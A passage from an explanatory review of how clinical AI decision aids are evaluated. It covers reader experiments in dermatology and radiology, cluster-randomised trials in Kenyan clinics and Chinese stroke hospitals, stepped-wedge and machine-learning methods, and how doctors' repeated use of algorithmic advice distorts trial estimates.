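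Even that finding may be less certain than it appears, because Groh and colleagues adjusted their standard errors for several answers coming from the same doctor, but not for many doctors judging the same image. The study used only about 90 images of the main diseases in dark skin and 190 in light skin. If the AI's benefit varied between images with a standard deviation of 15 points, the P value would rise from 0.008 to about 0.06. Recruiting another thousand doctors would not help, because the number of images limits this comparison, as the number of hospitals limited the one at Yale.

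Groh and colleagues also randomised the order of the three buttons on the screen. Putting "Keep my differential" at the top lowered the accuracy of the first diagnosis by 7 points among generalists and 12 among dermatologists, about as much as the AI had raised it.

### How many patients a clinic trial would need

An ordinary trial would include few of these patients. The prevalences that Groh and colleagues cite for the eight main diseases add up to about 4.7% of people, and more than half of that is atopic dermatitis. Suppose a trial enrols 10,000 people who match the general population, 15% of whom have dark skin. About 470 would have one of the eight diseases, and around 70 of those would have dark skin, or about 35 in each arm. By comparison, the generalists in the experiment gave about 800 diagnoses of these diseases in dark skin.

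The rarest of the eight diseases, a cancer called cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, affects fewer than one person in 10,000. A trial would have to enrol at least a million people to find 15 with this disease and dark skin. Researchers could find these patients much faster at a dermatology clinic, but that would be the wrong place to study generalists.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point difference among generalists, a trial would need about 12,000 patients with one of the eight diseases, or about 260,000 people from the general population. The three-way difference would be even harder to detect, requiring about 80 times as many patients as the average effect. With eight equal groups of N/8 patients, the variance of its estimate is 8 × σ²/(N/8), or 64σ²/N, which is 16 times that of the average effect. The difference is also less than half the size of the average gain (4 points against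 9).

### Follow-up experiments on skin tone

The ordinary AI in that experiment is weak by current standards. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, is a follow-up involving several of the same researchers. They trained the AI to perform similarly across skin tones and split the images equally between light and dark skin. Among 623 lay people distinguishing melanoma from harmless moles, AI raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, and the gap between skin tones fell from 3.3 points to 1.7.

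The gap was statistically significant without AI (confidence interval 0.9 to 5.7 points) but not with it (−0.7 to 4.1). The intervals overlap so much that the evidence for a narrower gap with AI is weak.

The follow-up also tested 153 primary-care doctors on a harder task with many possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI advice, which was right in about four cases in five, raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The doctors resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that doctors did best when the AI gave a prediction without an explanation. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its answer before forming their own. Groh and colleagues had participants answer before seeing the AI's advice, so their design may have tested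 that advice under the safest conditions.

Few others have studied the question. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) found 16 studies that compared doctors' or students' accuracy on light and dark skin. Only Groh and colleagues' study tested AI help, and none of the 16 took place where most patients have dark skin. Accuracy was lower on dark skin in 11 studies and higher in three, so the direction of the gap may depend on the disease.

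### Which radiologists benefit

Reader experiments can also compare individual clinicians, which the Taiwanese ECG trial could not do because it had too few flagged patients per physician. Yu and colleagues studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs. They measured the error in each estimate as its distance from the average estimate of five expert radiologists, on a scale of 0 to 100. The AI's effect ranged from reducing a radiologist's error by 1.44 points to increasing it by 1.30, while unassisted errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

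Some of this spread would arise by chance, so Yu and colleagues used a method called empirical Bayes, which moves each radiologist's result towards the average and moves noisier results further. After this correction, the half of the radiologists who benefited more improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36. The average effect was therefore close to zero, although the AI apparently helped some radiologists and hindered others.

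A hospital would want to know in advance which radiologists belong to which half. Yu and colleagues tested years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools, and none of them reliably predicted the effect of AI help. They also used a model that combined all three to sort radiologists by expected gain. The group expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the group expected to gain less improved by 0.09. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true difference of 0.4 points would still fit the data, and experience may matter somewhat.

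Weaker radiologists might be expected to benefit most from AI, and a careless analysis can show this pattern even when it doesn't exist. A radiologist who does unusually badly without AI by chance will look weak, and will then seem to improve with AI just by returning to their normal performance. This is regression to the mean. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure both skill and benefit, each extra point of unassisted error was associated with about 0.36 points of extra benefit. The relationship was no longer significant when they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, which they call split sampling.

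Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same dataset, using all 227 available radiologists and scoring each diagnosis as right or wrong. AI raised average accuracy by only 0.52 percentage points, from 90.09% to 90.61%. Martin also measured calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate than equally well-calibrated colleagues gained 0.69 points more from AI, and those who were one standard deviation better calibrated than equally accurate colleagues gained 0.49 points more.

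This makes sense because radiologists who know how often they are wrong should be better at deciding when to take advice. Martin also used split sampling, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the associations. But neither association was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu and colleagues' group, and Martin co-wrote the earlier work that proposed the idea, so it should be tested on new data.

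The accuracy of the AI's estimate mattered more than any trait of the radiologist. When the estimate was within 20 points of the experts', radiologists improved by 0.68 points on average. In the rare cases when it was more than 80 points off, they got worse by nearly 17 points. Yu and colleagues could not study whether radiologists got better at spotting bad advice with practice, a question closer to the one Wang and Baiocchi address.

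Several newer experiments find larger gains among juniors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), all eight pathologists improved with AI, the juniors by 12.5 points and the seniors by 4.4. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, three less experienced clinicians, who started well behind the two senior radiologists, improved significantly.

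These experiments collected many readings from very few readers. If the eight pathologists were four juniors and four seniors, and gains varied among people of the same rank with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 8.1-point difference between the ranks would have a standard error of 3.5. That is suggestive, but adding one more pathologist could change the conclusion. The results don't necessarily contradict Yu and colleagues, since juniors may gain more on tasks where the AI is much better than they are, and the chest X-ray predictions in that study were only about as good as a radiologist's.

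Doctors also differ in how often they take advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual physicians corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong first diagnoses with AI. The range was much wider in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, where evaluators chose radiation doses for cancer patients. The evaluators changed about half of their decisions, although most tests found no significant average shift. Among those judging lung cancer, the share of decisions changed ranged from none to all, depending on the evaluator.

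Better reporting would let researchers combine such experiments. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of AI help with finding lung nodules, included only paired experiments, and none had published results for individual readers and cases. Patient characteristics are also often missing, as *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* shows for products approved in Japan.

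### Randomising the patient's race and sex

A clinical trial cannot randomise a patient's race or sex, but an experiment can randomise which actor plays the patient. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to watch a video of either a white man or a Black woman playing a patient with possible heart trouble. Both actors used the same script. The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment, saw advice from the language model GPT-4, and could then change their answers.

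Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. The gain was 18 points in both groups, and the interaction test gave P = 0.88. Goh and colleagues conclude that the AI improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias.

That conclusion is too strong for 25 physicians per group. If individual gains varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of 5.7 points. The experiment would then have had about a 14% chance of detecting a 5-point difference like the one among Groh and colleagues' generalists. Race and sex also changed together, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. The experiment used only one case and one actor of each kind.

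The physicians' starting scores were higher with the Black woman, even though an earlier experiment with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that being watched by a researcher on a video call may have changed how the physicians behaved.

### Using reader experiments to plan trials

Knowing they are being tested may change doctors' accuracy more than it changes the measured effect of AI, because they know it both with and without AI. It could still distort the effect if they check the AI's advice more carefully than they would at the end of a long clinic, or less carefully because no patient will be harmed. Groh and colleagues offered generalists $5 and dermatologists $10 for taking part.

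A more serious objection is that diagnosing from images differs from seeing patients in a clinic. Doctors in the skin experiment could not touch the rash, change the light or ask how long it had been there. *Man, Machine, or Both?* adds that reader studies use lesions that someone has already selected, cropped and confirmed. The mix of diseases was also artificial, because 78% of the images showed one of the eight diseases the AI recognises, which made its task easier. In general practice, the AI would often suggest one of those diseases for patients who have something else, so the average benefit could shrink or even turn into harm.

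Some experiments leave out the AI's mistakes. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* used only cases that the AI had read correctly, so the physicians never had a chance to follow bad advice. Other experiments try to get closer to a real visit. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians questioned a simulated patient by voice, and the investigators looked at whether the physicians followed wrong suggestions.

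None of these experiments measured patients' health, and a gap in diagnosis may not lead to a gap in health. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, generalists were 4.4 points more likely to refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist than patients with light skin, which might make up for some of their missed diagnoses. But both kinds of doctor were less likely to order a biopsy for T-cell lymphoma when the patient had dark skin, and a delay in diagnosing that disease could be dangerous.

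Investigators can use a reader experiment to choose the few subgroups to name in a clinical trial's protocol and to predict the direction of each difference, but a hospital cannot use one to decide whether to buy the software. Given Groh and colleagues' results, investigators testing AI skin diagnosis in primary care should plan to compare light and dark skin and predict a smaller gain on dark skin. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* recommends measuring skin tone where possible, because broad racial categories are a poor substitute for pigmentation.

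Knowing the subgroup in advance also lets investigators recruit more patients from it. If half of the trial's patients had dark skin instead of 15%, detecting the 5-point difference would require about 6,800 patients with one of the eight diseases, down from about 12,000. Comparing kinds of doctor would also require recruiting many doctors of each kind.

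## Randomising clinicians in Kenya and hospitals in China

Two large trials published in 2026 randomised clinicians or hospitals instead of patients. One gave a language model to half of the clinicians in a chain of Kenyan clinics, and the other gave a stroke system to about half of 77 Chinese hospitals. Cluster randomisation limits spillover between trial arms. It makes the estimate of the average effect less precise, but many subgroup comparisons lose almost no precision.

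### AI Consult in 16 Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's AI Consult tool as a safety net that looks for errors in the officer's notes and decisions. In the trial, it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. The tool read what the officer typed into the record and returned a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

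Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 with AI Consult and 51 without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomised officers rather than patients because they doubted that an officer could use the AI for one patient and then treat the next without being influenced by it.

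The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, P = 0.13). The interval corresponds to a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

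The raw percentages slightly favour the control arm, with an odds ratio of 1.08, while the adjusted figure favours the AI, probably because the two arms drew their patients from different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI arm and 9% in the control arm, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI arm and 13% of the control arm. If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied more of the AI arm's patients, the raw comparison would hide a benefit. The adjustment is reasonable, but it changed the direction of the result, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. Randomising patients within each clinic would have prevented most of this imbalance. Randomising officers within each clinic would have helped less, because each clinic had only about six officers and some may have seen far more patients than others.

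AI Consult improved the notes. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the AI, while the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. However, officers could copy the AI's text into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. Correct use of antibiotics did not differ detectably (odds ratio 0.86, 0.48 to 1.55). Patients in the AI arm did spend about $0.15 less on antibiotics, which is more than the model's cost of $0.04 per visit.

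Randomising officers did not rule out spillover. Officers in different arms worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other, and a configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to AI Consult. Korom and colleagues had also studied an almost identical tool across about 40,000 visits in the same network. Control officers who had used it then could have kept what they learned, which restricting logins would not prevent.

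### Patients, clinics and officers at Penda

Agweyu and colleagues planned subgroup analyses by patient age, type of condition and time of visit, and found no evidence that the effect differed between subgroups. The trial had only 196 treatment failures, so it had little chance of detecting a difference. The table gives the number of failures expected in each subgroup at the average failure rate, and the smallest ratio between the two odds ratios that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting, ignoring clustering.

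| Comparison | Patients | Expected failures | Smallest detectable ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 3,553 and 5,794 | 75 and 121 | 2.3 |
| Sentinel conditions and others | 1,098 and 8,249 | 23 and 173 | 3.5 |
| Weekend and weekday | 561 and 8,786 | 12 and 184 | 5.4 |
| Night and day | 356 and 8,991 | 7 and 189 | 8.1 |

The sentinel conditions were hypertension, diabetes and malnutrition. Even for a subgroup effect by age to be detectable, the AI would have had to halve the odds of failure in one age group and raise them by 15% in the other.

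The results by clinic are limited evidence that the AI's effect was consistent. The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model produces some of that agreement by pulling each clinic's estimate towards the average. Each clinic had 12 failures on average, and one had only 24 control patients. Agweyu and colleagues describe the variation between clinics as low, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the log-odds scale. At that value, most clinics would have odds ratios between about 0.5 and 1.2. But the interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.01 to 0.67, and at the upper end most odds ratios would fall between about 0.2 and 2.8.

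The investigators did not report results by type of officer, although they recorded each officer's years since qualifying and time at Penda and adjusted for both in one analysis. Such results would have been useful because officers could differ widely in how they responded to the AI's advice. When the AI raised a red alert, officers followed its advice fully in 20% of the reviewed cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians rated 92% of that advice as safe and appropriate.

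### What clustering costs the average effect

The precision lost to clustering depends on the size of the clusters and on the intracluster correlation. Suppose every cluster has m patients, outcomes have variance σ², and the intracluster correlation is r. The mean outcome of a cluster then has variance

rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/m = σ²/m × (1 + (m − 1)r)

With m unrelated patients, the variance of their mean would be σ²/m. The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is the design effect. To estimate the average effect as precisely as a trial that randomises individual patients, a cluster-randomised trial needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many patients.

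Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies an intracluster correlation of 0.0056:

1 + 89 × 0.0056 = 1.5

The target of 9,000 patients was therefore statistically equivalent to 6,000 independent patients. Doubling the number of patients per officer would raise the design effect to 2.0, so 18,000 patients would be equivalent to 9,000 independent ones. Doubling the number of officers instead would make the 18,000 equivalent to 12,000.

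The plan was about right. If patients had been independent, the number of failures would have given a standard error of about 0.145 for the log odds ratio. The published confidence interval implies a standard error of 0.172, so the variance was about 1.4 times as large.

### A stroke system in 77 Chinese hospitals

*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports the GOLDEN BRIDGE II trial, which randomised whole hospitals to work with or without a decision support system. The system analysed brain scans, classified the cause of each stroke and recommended treatments from clinical guidelines. Between January 2021 and June 2023, 38 hospitals with the system enrolled 11,054 patients, and 39 hospitals without it enrolled 10,549.

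| Outcome | With the system | Usual care | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stroke, heart attack or vascular death within 3 months | 2.9% | 3.9% | Hazard ratio 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| The same within 12 months | 4.0% | 5.5% | Hazard ratio 0.73 (0.56 to 0.95) |
| Recommended care delivered | 91.4% | 89.8% | Odds ratio 1.21 (1.17 to 1.26) |

Disability, deaths from all causes and bleeding did not differ significantly.

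The 736 vascular events within three months would have given a much narrower confidence interval if patients' outcomes had been independent. The published interval implies a design effect of about 2.6, which with 281 patients per hospital means an intracluster correlation of about 0.0058. That correlation is almost the same as the Kenyan figure, but the design effect is larger in China because the clusters are three times the size. The 21,603 patients gave about as much information about the average effect as roughly 8,200 independent patients would have.

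The confidence interval for recommended care looks too narrow to account for much clustering within hospitals. The estimate is based on some 163,000 acts of care, or about 2,100 per hospital. If acts of care were only as similar within a hospital as vascular events were, the interval would be about 1.07 to 1.37. Acts of care usually vary more between hospitals than patients' outcomes do, so the interval should probably be wider still.

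Clustering may also partly explain why the trial's reported effect on deaths changed. NeuroNews International's *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) gave conference figures in which the system also reduced deaths, with hazard ratios of 0.78 at six months (P = 0.007) and 0.77 at 12 months (P < 0.001), but the published paper found no significant difference in deaths. Treating every patient as independent gives very similar P values from the reported death rates, so the conference analysis probably made little allowance for clustering by hospital. A design effect of 2.6 would raise the P values to about 0.10 and 0.03.

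The fall in vascular events is large for such a small change in measured care. Patients with the system received about 12 more recommended treatments or tests per 100 people, and had one fewer vascular event per 100. It would be remarkable if every 12 extra treatments or tests prevented one event within three months. The system may have improved care in ways that the quality measure missed, such as matching the drug to the cause of the stroke. Or hospitals with the system may have enrolled different patients. The trial was open-label, so hospitals knew their arm (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and differences in enrolment had already forced the HiLo dialysis trial to stop randomising facilities. The investigators also cautioned that patterns of care, including outpatient care after discharge, might have differed (BMJ Group, *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke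 care*).

The trial was well set up to compare types of hospital. According to MedPath, which copies the trial's registration, the investigators stratified the hospitals by grade (secondary or tertiary) and region before randomising them, so that each arm had a similar mix. The paper's abstract gives only average effects. With hospitals split equally between two types, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in effect between them only if the hazard ratios differed by a factor of about 2.0, for example 0.53 in secondary hospitals and 1.04 in tertiary ones.

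Such a comparison would still be much more informative about hospitals in general than the one at Yale, where the apparent harm rested on two non-teaching hospitals. But the Yale trial had patients in both arms at every hospital, which made it possible to detect extra deaths at a particular one. In GOLDEN BRIDGE II, each hospital was in only one arm, so the trial has no randomised estimate of the system's effect at any single hospital.

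### Why patient subgroups escape the penalty

Detecting a difference in effect between two equal groups of patients in GOLDEN BRIDGE II, such as those above and below the median age, would have required their hazard ratios to differ by a factor of only about 1.5. Comparisons between patient subgroups can avoid most of the design effect because each hospital has patients in both groups.

To see why, suppose every hospital treats equal numbers of men and women. Each patient's outcome is the sum of a part shared by everyone in the hospital, with variance rσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − r)σ². Subtracting the women's average from the men's average in the same hospital removes the shared part, and the gap that remains has variance 4(1 − r)σ²/m. The interaction is the difference between the average gap in hospitals with the AI and the average gap in hospitals without it. With N patients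 in total, half in each arm, its variance is

16(1 − r)σ²/N

For N independent patients, the variance would be 16σ²/N. Cluster randomisation therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − r, which is slightly less than 1, so the comparison loses no precision.

The full design effect applies when the effect modifier is the same for everyone in a cluster. A hospital is either secondary or tertiary, so comparing the two types means comparing different hospitals, and the differences between hospitals do not cancel.

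Yang and colleagues published a formula in 2020 that also covers the cases in between. It uses the intracluster correlation of the modifier itself, written s here, which is 0 if the modifier varies independently among patients and 1 if everyone in a cluster shares it. The variance of the interaction, relative to independent patients, is

(1 − r)(1 + (m − 1)r) / (1 + (m − 2)r − (m − 1)rs)

When s = 1, this equals the ordinary design effect, and when s = 0, it approaches 1 − r as clusters grow. The table shows its values for clusters like those in the two trials.

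| Effect modifier | s | Kenya (m = 90, r = 0.0056) | China (m = 281, r = 0.0058) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, if every cluster has a similar mix | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Income, if patients in a cluster are somewhat alike | 0.2 | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| Ethnicity, if clusters are quite segregated | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Officer's experience or type of hospital | 1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

A clustered trial can therefore compare the effect in men and women nearly as precisely as a trial of independent patients, even if it estimates the average effect much less precisely. It still needs the large sample that any interaction test requires.

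The formula assumes that, apart from chance and the effect of the AI, the gap between men and women would be the same in every hospital. If the gap varies for other reasons, the comparison loses some precision. Investigators also have to analyse individual records. *Design and Analytic Methods to Evaluate Multilevel Interventions to Reduce Health Disparities* (Murray and Goodman, 2024) discusses work on a vaccination trial in care homes. That work found adequate power for subgroup effects only when the analysis used individual characteristics and individual outcomes. Reducing each home to a single vaccination rate lost most of that power.

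### When randomising clusters is worth it

Without spillover, it is usually better to randomise patients within clinicians than to randomise clinicians, even when the aim is to compare kinds of clinician. If patients are randomised, each clinician treats patients in both arms, so the clinician's general level of skill cancels out. Had Penda randomised patients, a comparison of equal numbers of experienced and inexperienced officers could have detected a ratio as small as 2.2 between the two groups' odds ratios. With officers randomised, the smallest detectable ratio would have been 2.6.

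Real differences in how much clinicians gain from the AI limit both designs. They usually limit a trial more when it randomises clinicians, because only half of the clinicians then use the AI and provide information about its effect.

The main reasons to randomise clusters are therefore spillover and how hospitals will use the AI. Spillover has to be fairly large before randomising clusters gives a better chance of detecting the average effect than randomising patients. With a design effect of 1.5, as planned in Kenya, spillover would have to remove more than 18% of the effect (1 − 1/√1.5). With a design effect of 2.6, as in China, it would have to remove more than 38%. Below those levels, a trial that randomises patients needs fewer people to detect the effect, although it underestimates the effect's size.

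For differences between patient subgroups, however, cluster randomisation reduces precision very little, so even slight spillover that shrinks the difference in effect between men and women is a reason to prefer it. An investigator interested mainly in patient subgroups may reasonably randomise clinicians, even if one interested mainly in the average effect would not.

How an intervention will be deployed can matter more than either calculation. Heagerty, in *Cluster Randomized Trials*, gives the example of posters that remind hospital staff to wash their hands. Investigators cannot display them for one patient and hide them for the next, and they want to know what happens when a whole ward has them. The Chinese stroke system came with training for physicians and became part of each hospital's information system. A hospital that buys it will give it to everyone, and colleagues may then teach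 each other how to use it. Randomising hospitals includes that teaching in the measured effect, whereas randomising patients would count it as spillover.

### Switching on the AI one city at a time

Investigators with few clusters can use a stepped-wedge design, observing each cluster both without and with the AI. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (Bueno da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial in nine Brazilian cities. General practitioners read chest X-rays on their own at first, and later with LuAna, an AI tool developed with the country's health ministry. The cities switch at randomly assigned monthly intervals and then keep the AI. The investigators compare the readings with a consensus of chest radiologists. They planned to collect data from January to September 2026 and publish the results by January 2027.

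A parallel trial would have put four cities in one arm and five in the other, and a single unusual city could have distorted the results. In the stepped-wedge trial, each city also serves as its own control, so lasting differences between cities cancel out. The gradual start lets staff set up a few places at a time, and cities may be more willing to join because all of them eventually get the AI.

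The drawback is that the months with the AI are on average later than the months without it, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the AI. In the made-up example below, the AI does nothing, but doctors' accuracy rises by 3 percentage points a month as they get used to the study. Bold figures are from months with the AI.

| City | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
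|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | **73%** | **76%** | **79%** |
| B | 70% | 73% | **76%** | **79%** |
| C | 70% | 73% | 76% | **79%** |

Accuracy averages 77% with the AI and 72% without it, a 5-point gain that the AI did not cause. Comparing cities within the same month removes the error. In month 2, for instance, city A has the AI, B and C do not, and all three score 73%. Bueno da Silva and colleagues note that repeated measurements allow an adjustment for such trends. Their trial will probably need this adjustment because it runs from the Brazilian summer into the winter, when doctors in much of the country see more respiratory infections.

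Using a single time trend for all doctors can bias subgroup comparisons. If junior doctors improve with practice and senior doctors do not, the trend will be too shallow for the juniors and too steep for the seniors. The AI will then appear to help juniors and harm seniors even if it has no effect on either group. Investigators can fit a separate trend for each group, but nine cities provide little data for estimating several.

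Murray and Goodman warn that the standard analysis assumes an immediate and constant effect, and can be very misleading if the AI's effect changes as doctors use it. Suppose accuracy in the three cities has no time trend, and the AI adds 2 points in a city's first month of use, 4 in the second and 6 in the third. An analysis with one term for each city, one for each month and a single AI effect gives an estimate of 1 point, lower than the true effect at any stage. The estimate is too low because cities that already have the AI serve as controls for those that have just switched, and the analysis attributes their continuing improvement to a calendar trend. Estimating a separate effect for each month of use avoids the error but requires more data.

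In the Brazilian protocol, once a city has switched, doctors still record their own reading before they see the AI's, and can then revise it. This guards against time trends, because the comparison is between two readings of the same X-ray. Comparing the unaided readings before and after the switch could also show whether doctors read differently when they know they will see the AI's reading, provided the analysis allows for time trends.

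This kind of trial can also use silent scores. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports a trial of software for detecting blocked arteries in the brain. Every hospital sent its scans to the software from the start, but clinicians received alerts only from a date set in advance for their hospital.

### Estimating individual effects with machine learning

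Machine-learning methods can search for effects that depend on a combination of characteristics, such as an AI system that helps older patients only in small hospitals, but most of these methods treat patients as independent. Li, Harhay and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Estimate Individualized Treatment Effects in Cluster-Randomized Trials*, published in April, adapt and compare ten methods for clustered data. The quantity they estimate is

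effect(x, v) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x, V = v]

Here Y(1) is a patient's outcome if their cluster receives the intervention, and Y(0) is their outcome if it does not. X is the patient's characteristics and V is the cluster's. The result is an average over patients with characteristics x in clusters with characteristics v. It is not strictly an individual effect, because two patients with the same recorded characteristics in similar hospitals get the same estimate.

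Several of the methods use Bayesian additive regression trees, which predict an outcome by adding up many small decision trees:

1. The model learns to predict outcomes from the patient's characteristics, the cluster's characteristics and the arm. A separate term for each cluster absorbs unrecorded reasons for its patients to do better or worse.
2. For each patient, it predicts the outcome with the intervention and without it, and subtracts one from the other.
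3. It repeats this for many versions of the trees that fit the data, and the spread of the answers shows how uncertain the estimate is.

A related method, the Bayesian causal forest, uses one set of trees to predict the patient's outlook and another to estimate the intervention's effect. It keeps the second set simpler, so that differences in effect appear only when the data support them. Causal forests instead use some of the data to choose the subgroups and the rest to estimate the effects within them, which also guards against false patterns.

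Li and colleagues tested the methods on simulated trials, because in a real trial nobody observes the same patient both with and without the intervention. They varied the number of patients, the intracluster correlation and how much the effect differed between patients. They then checked how close the estimates came to the true effects and how reliable the stated uncertainty was. They also applied the methods to a cluster-randomised trial of blood-pressure care in Ghana.

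The methods could not yet be applied directly to either the Kenyan or the Chinese trial. Li and colleagues studied continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure, whereas the main outcomes in those trials were whether an event happened. Their cluster terms account for differences between hospitals in how well patients do, but not for differences in the intervention's effect that recorded characteristics do not explain. If an AI system works better in some hospitals for unrecorded reasons, the estimates by type of hospital could look more certain than they are. Flexible models also need plenty of data, and although GOLDEN BRIDGE II had 21,603 patients, it had only 77 hospitals from which to learn which kinds of hospital benefit.

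## A proposed design for measuring how doctors change with repeated use of an algorithm

In a trial that randomises patients, each doctor typically sees the AI's advice for about half of their patients. If their hospital adopted the AI, they would see it for all of them. So if doctors change as they use the AI, the trial measures its effect on doctors with about half the experience of it that they would have in practice. Randomising doctors or hospitals largely avoids this problem, but it does not show how doctors change. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design that measures this change.

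### How one patient's assignment can affect another's care

The usual analysis of a randomised trial assumes that a patient's outcome depends on their own assignment and nobody else's. Statisticians call this no interference, and it is part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption" (SUTVA). It can fail because doctors remember the advice they saw for earlier patients. Suppose a doctor's tenth patient is in the AI arm. If the first nine were too, the doctor may have come to trust the advice and follow it. If the first nine were controls, the doctor is seeing the advice for the first time and may ignore it. The tenth patient's care can therefore depend on how the first nine were assigned.

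This carry-over can affect both arms. Control patients may benefit because the doctor remembers a sign that the AI once pointed out, or suffer because the doctor has lost the habit of looking for it. In the AI arm, the doctor is less used to the advice than if it appeared for every patient. The distortion in the AI arm is easier to overlook because it can occur even when control patients receive the same care they would have had without a trial.

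Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, proved that the assumption fails under simple conditions. The algorithm's advice must sometimes differ from the person's own decision, and their willingness to follow it must depend on the advice they have seen before. They wrote about judges who see risk scores for defendants, but the argument applies equally to doctors. They describe three ways in which willingness could change:

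- **Exposure.** People follow the advice more as they see it for a larger share of their cases, partly because they like to decide every case in the same way.
- **Limited capacity.** People can respond to only so many warnings, so they follow the advice less as the share of cases with a high-risk warning rises.
- **Low trust.** People follow the advice less as they see more of its mistakes.

The direction of the error depends on which of these applies. In the made-up example below, an algorithm recommends treatment for 20 percentage points more patients than doctors would treat on their own. Doctors start with a 50% chance of following advice they disagree with. Under each model, that chance rises or falls by 0.4 percentage points for every percentage point of the relevant share. Half the patients have a high-risk score, and a quarter of the advice is wrong.

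| Model | Chance of following the advice, if all patients have it | If half have it | Rise in treatment, if all patients have it | Rise measured by randomising patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 90% | 70% | 18 points | 14 points |
| Limited capacity | 30% | 40% | 6 points | 8 points |
| Low trust | 40% | 45% | 8 points | 9 points |

Randomising patients understates the effect if exposure makes doctors more willing to follow the AI, and overstates it if warnings or mistakes wear them out. The error is proportional to the average difference between the advice and the doctor's own decisions, which can vary between subgroups. Raji and Liu used data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to simulate different ways of dividing cases among judges. The measured effect on decisions changed up to tenfold for non-white women but hardly at all for white men.

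The investigators in the Wisconsin trial tested for spillover and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected the kind they describe, because it reshuffled the order in which the judge saw the score but always kept the score on about half of the cases. In their models, the judge's willingness to follow the score becomes steady once the share of cases with a score does, and the order then no longer affects it.

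### Four effects of repeated advice

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects by comparing doctors with different histories at the same point in a trial. The last column of the table gives an invented example. At their 50th patient, doctors who have never had the algorithm's advice make the right decision 70% of the time. Doctors who get it for the first time are right 78% of the time, and those who have always had it are right 75% of the time. Doctors who had it for 49 patients and then lost it are right 67% of the time.

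| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Advice for every patient so far, against none | +5 points |
| Immediate | Advice for the first time now, against none | +8 points |
| Habituation | Advice for every patient so far, against advice for the first time now | −3 points |
| Skilling | Advice until now but not for this patient, against none | −3 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Hospitals usually want to know this total, but the same 5 points could also come from an AI that did nothing at first and became useful with practice. The remedy depends on how the effect changes with use. If the benefit fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or showing the advice only where it is most likely to help. If the AI does harm at first and helps later, doctors could practise on simulated cases before using it on patients.

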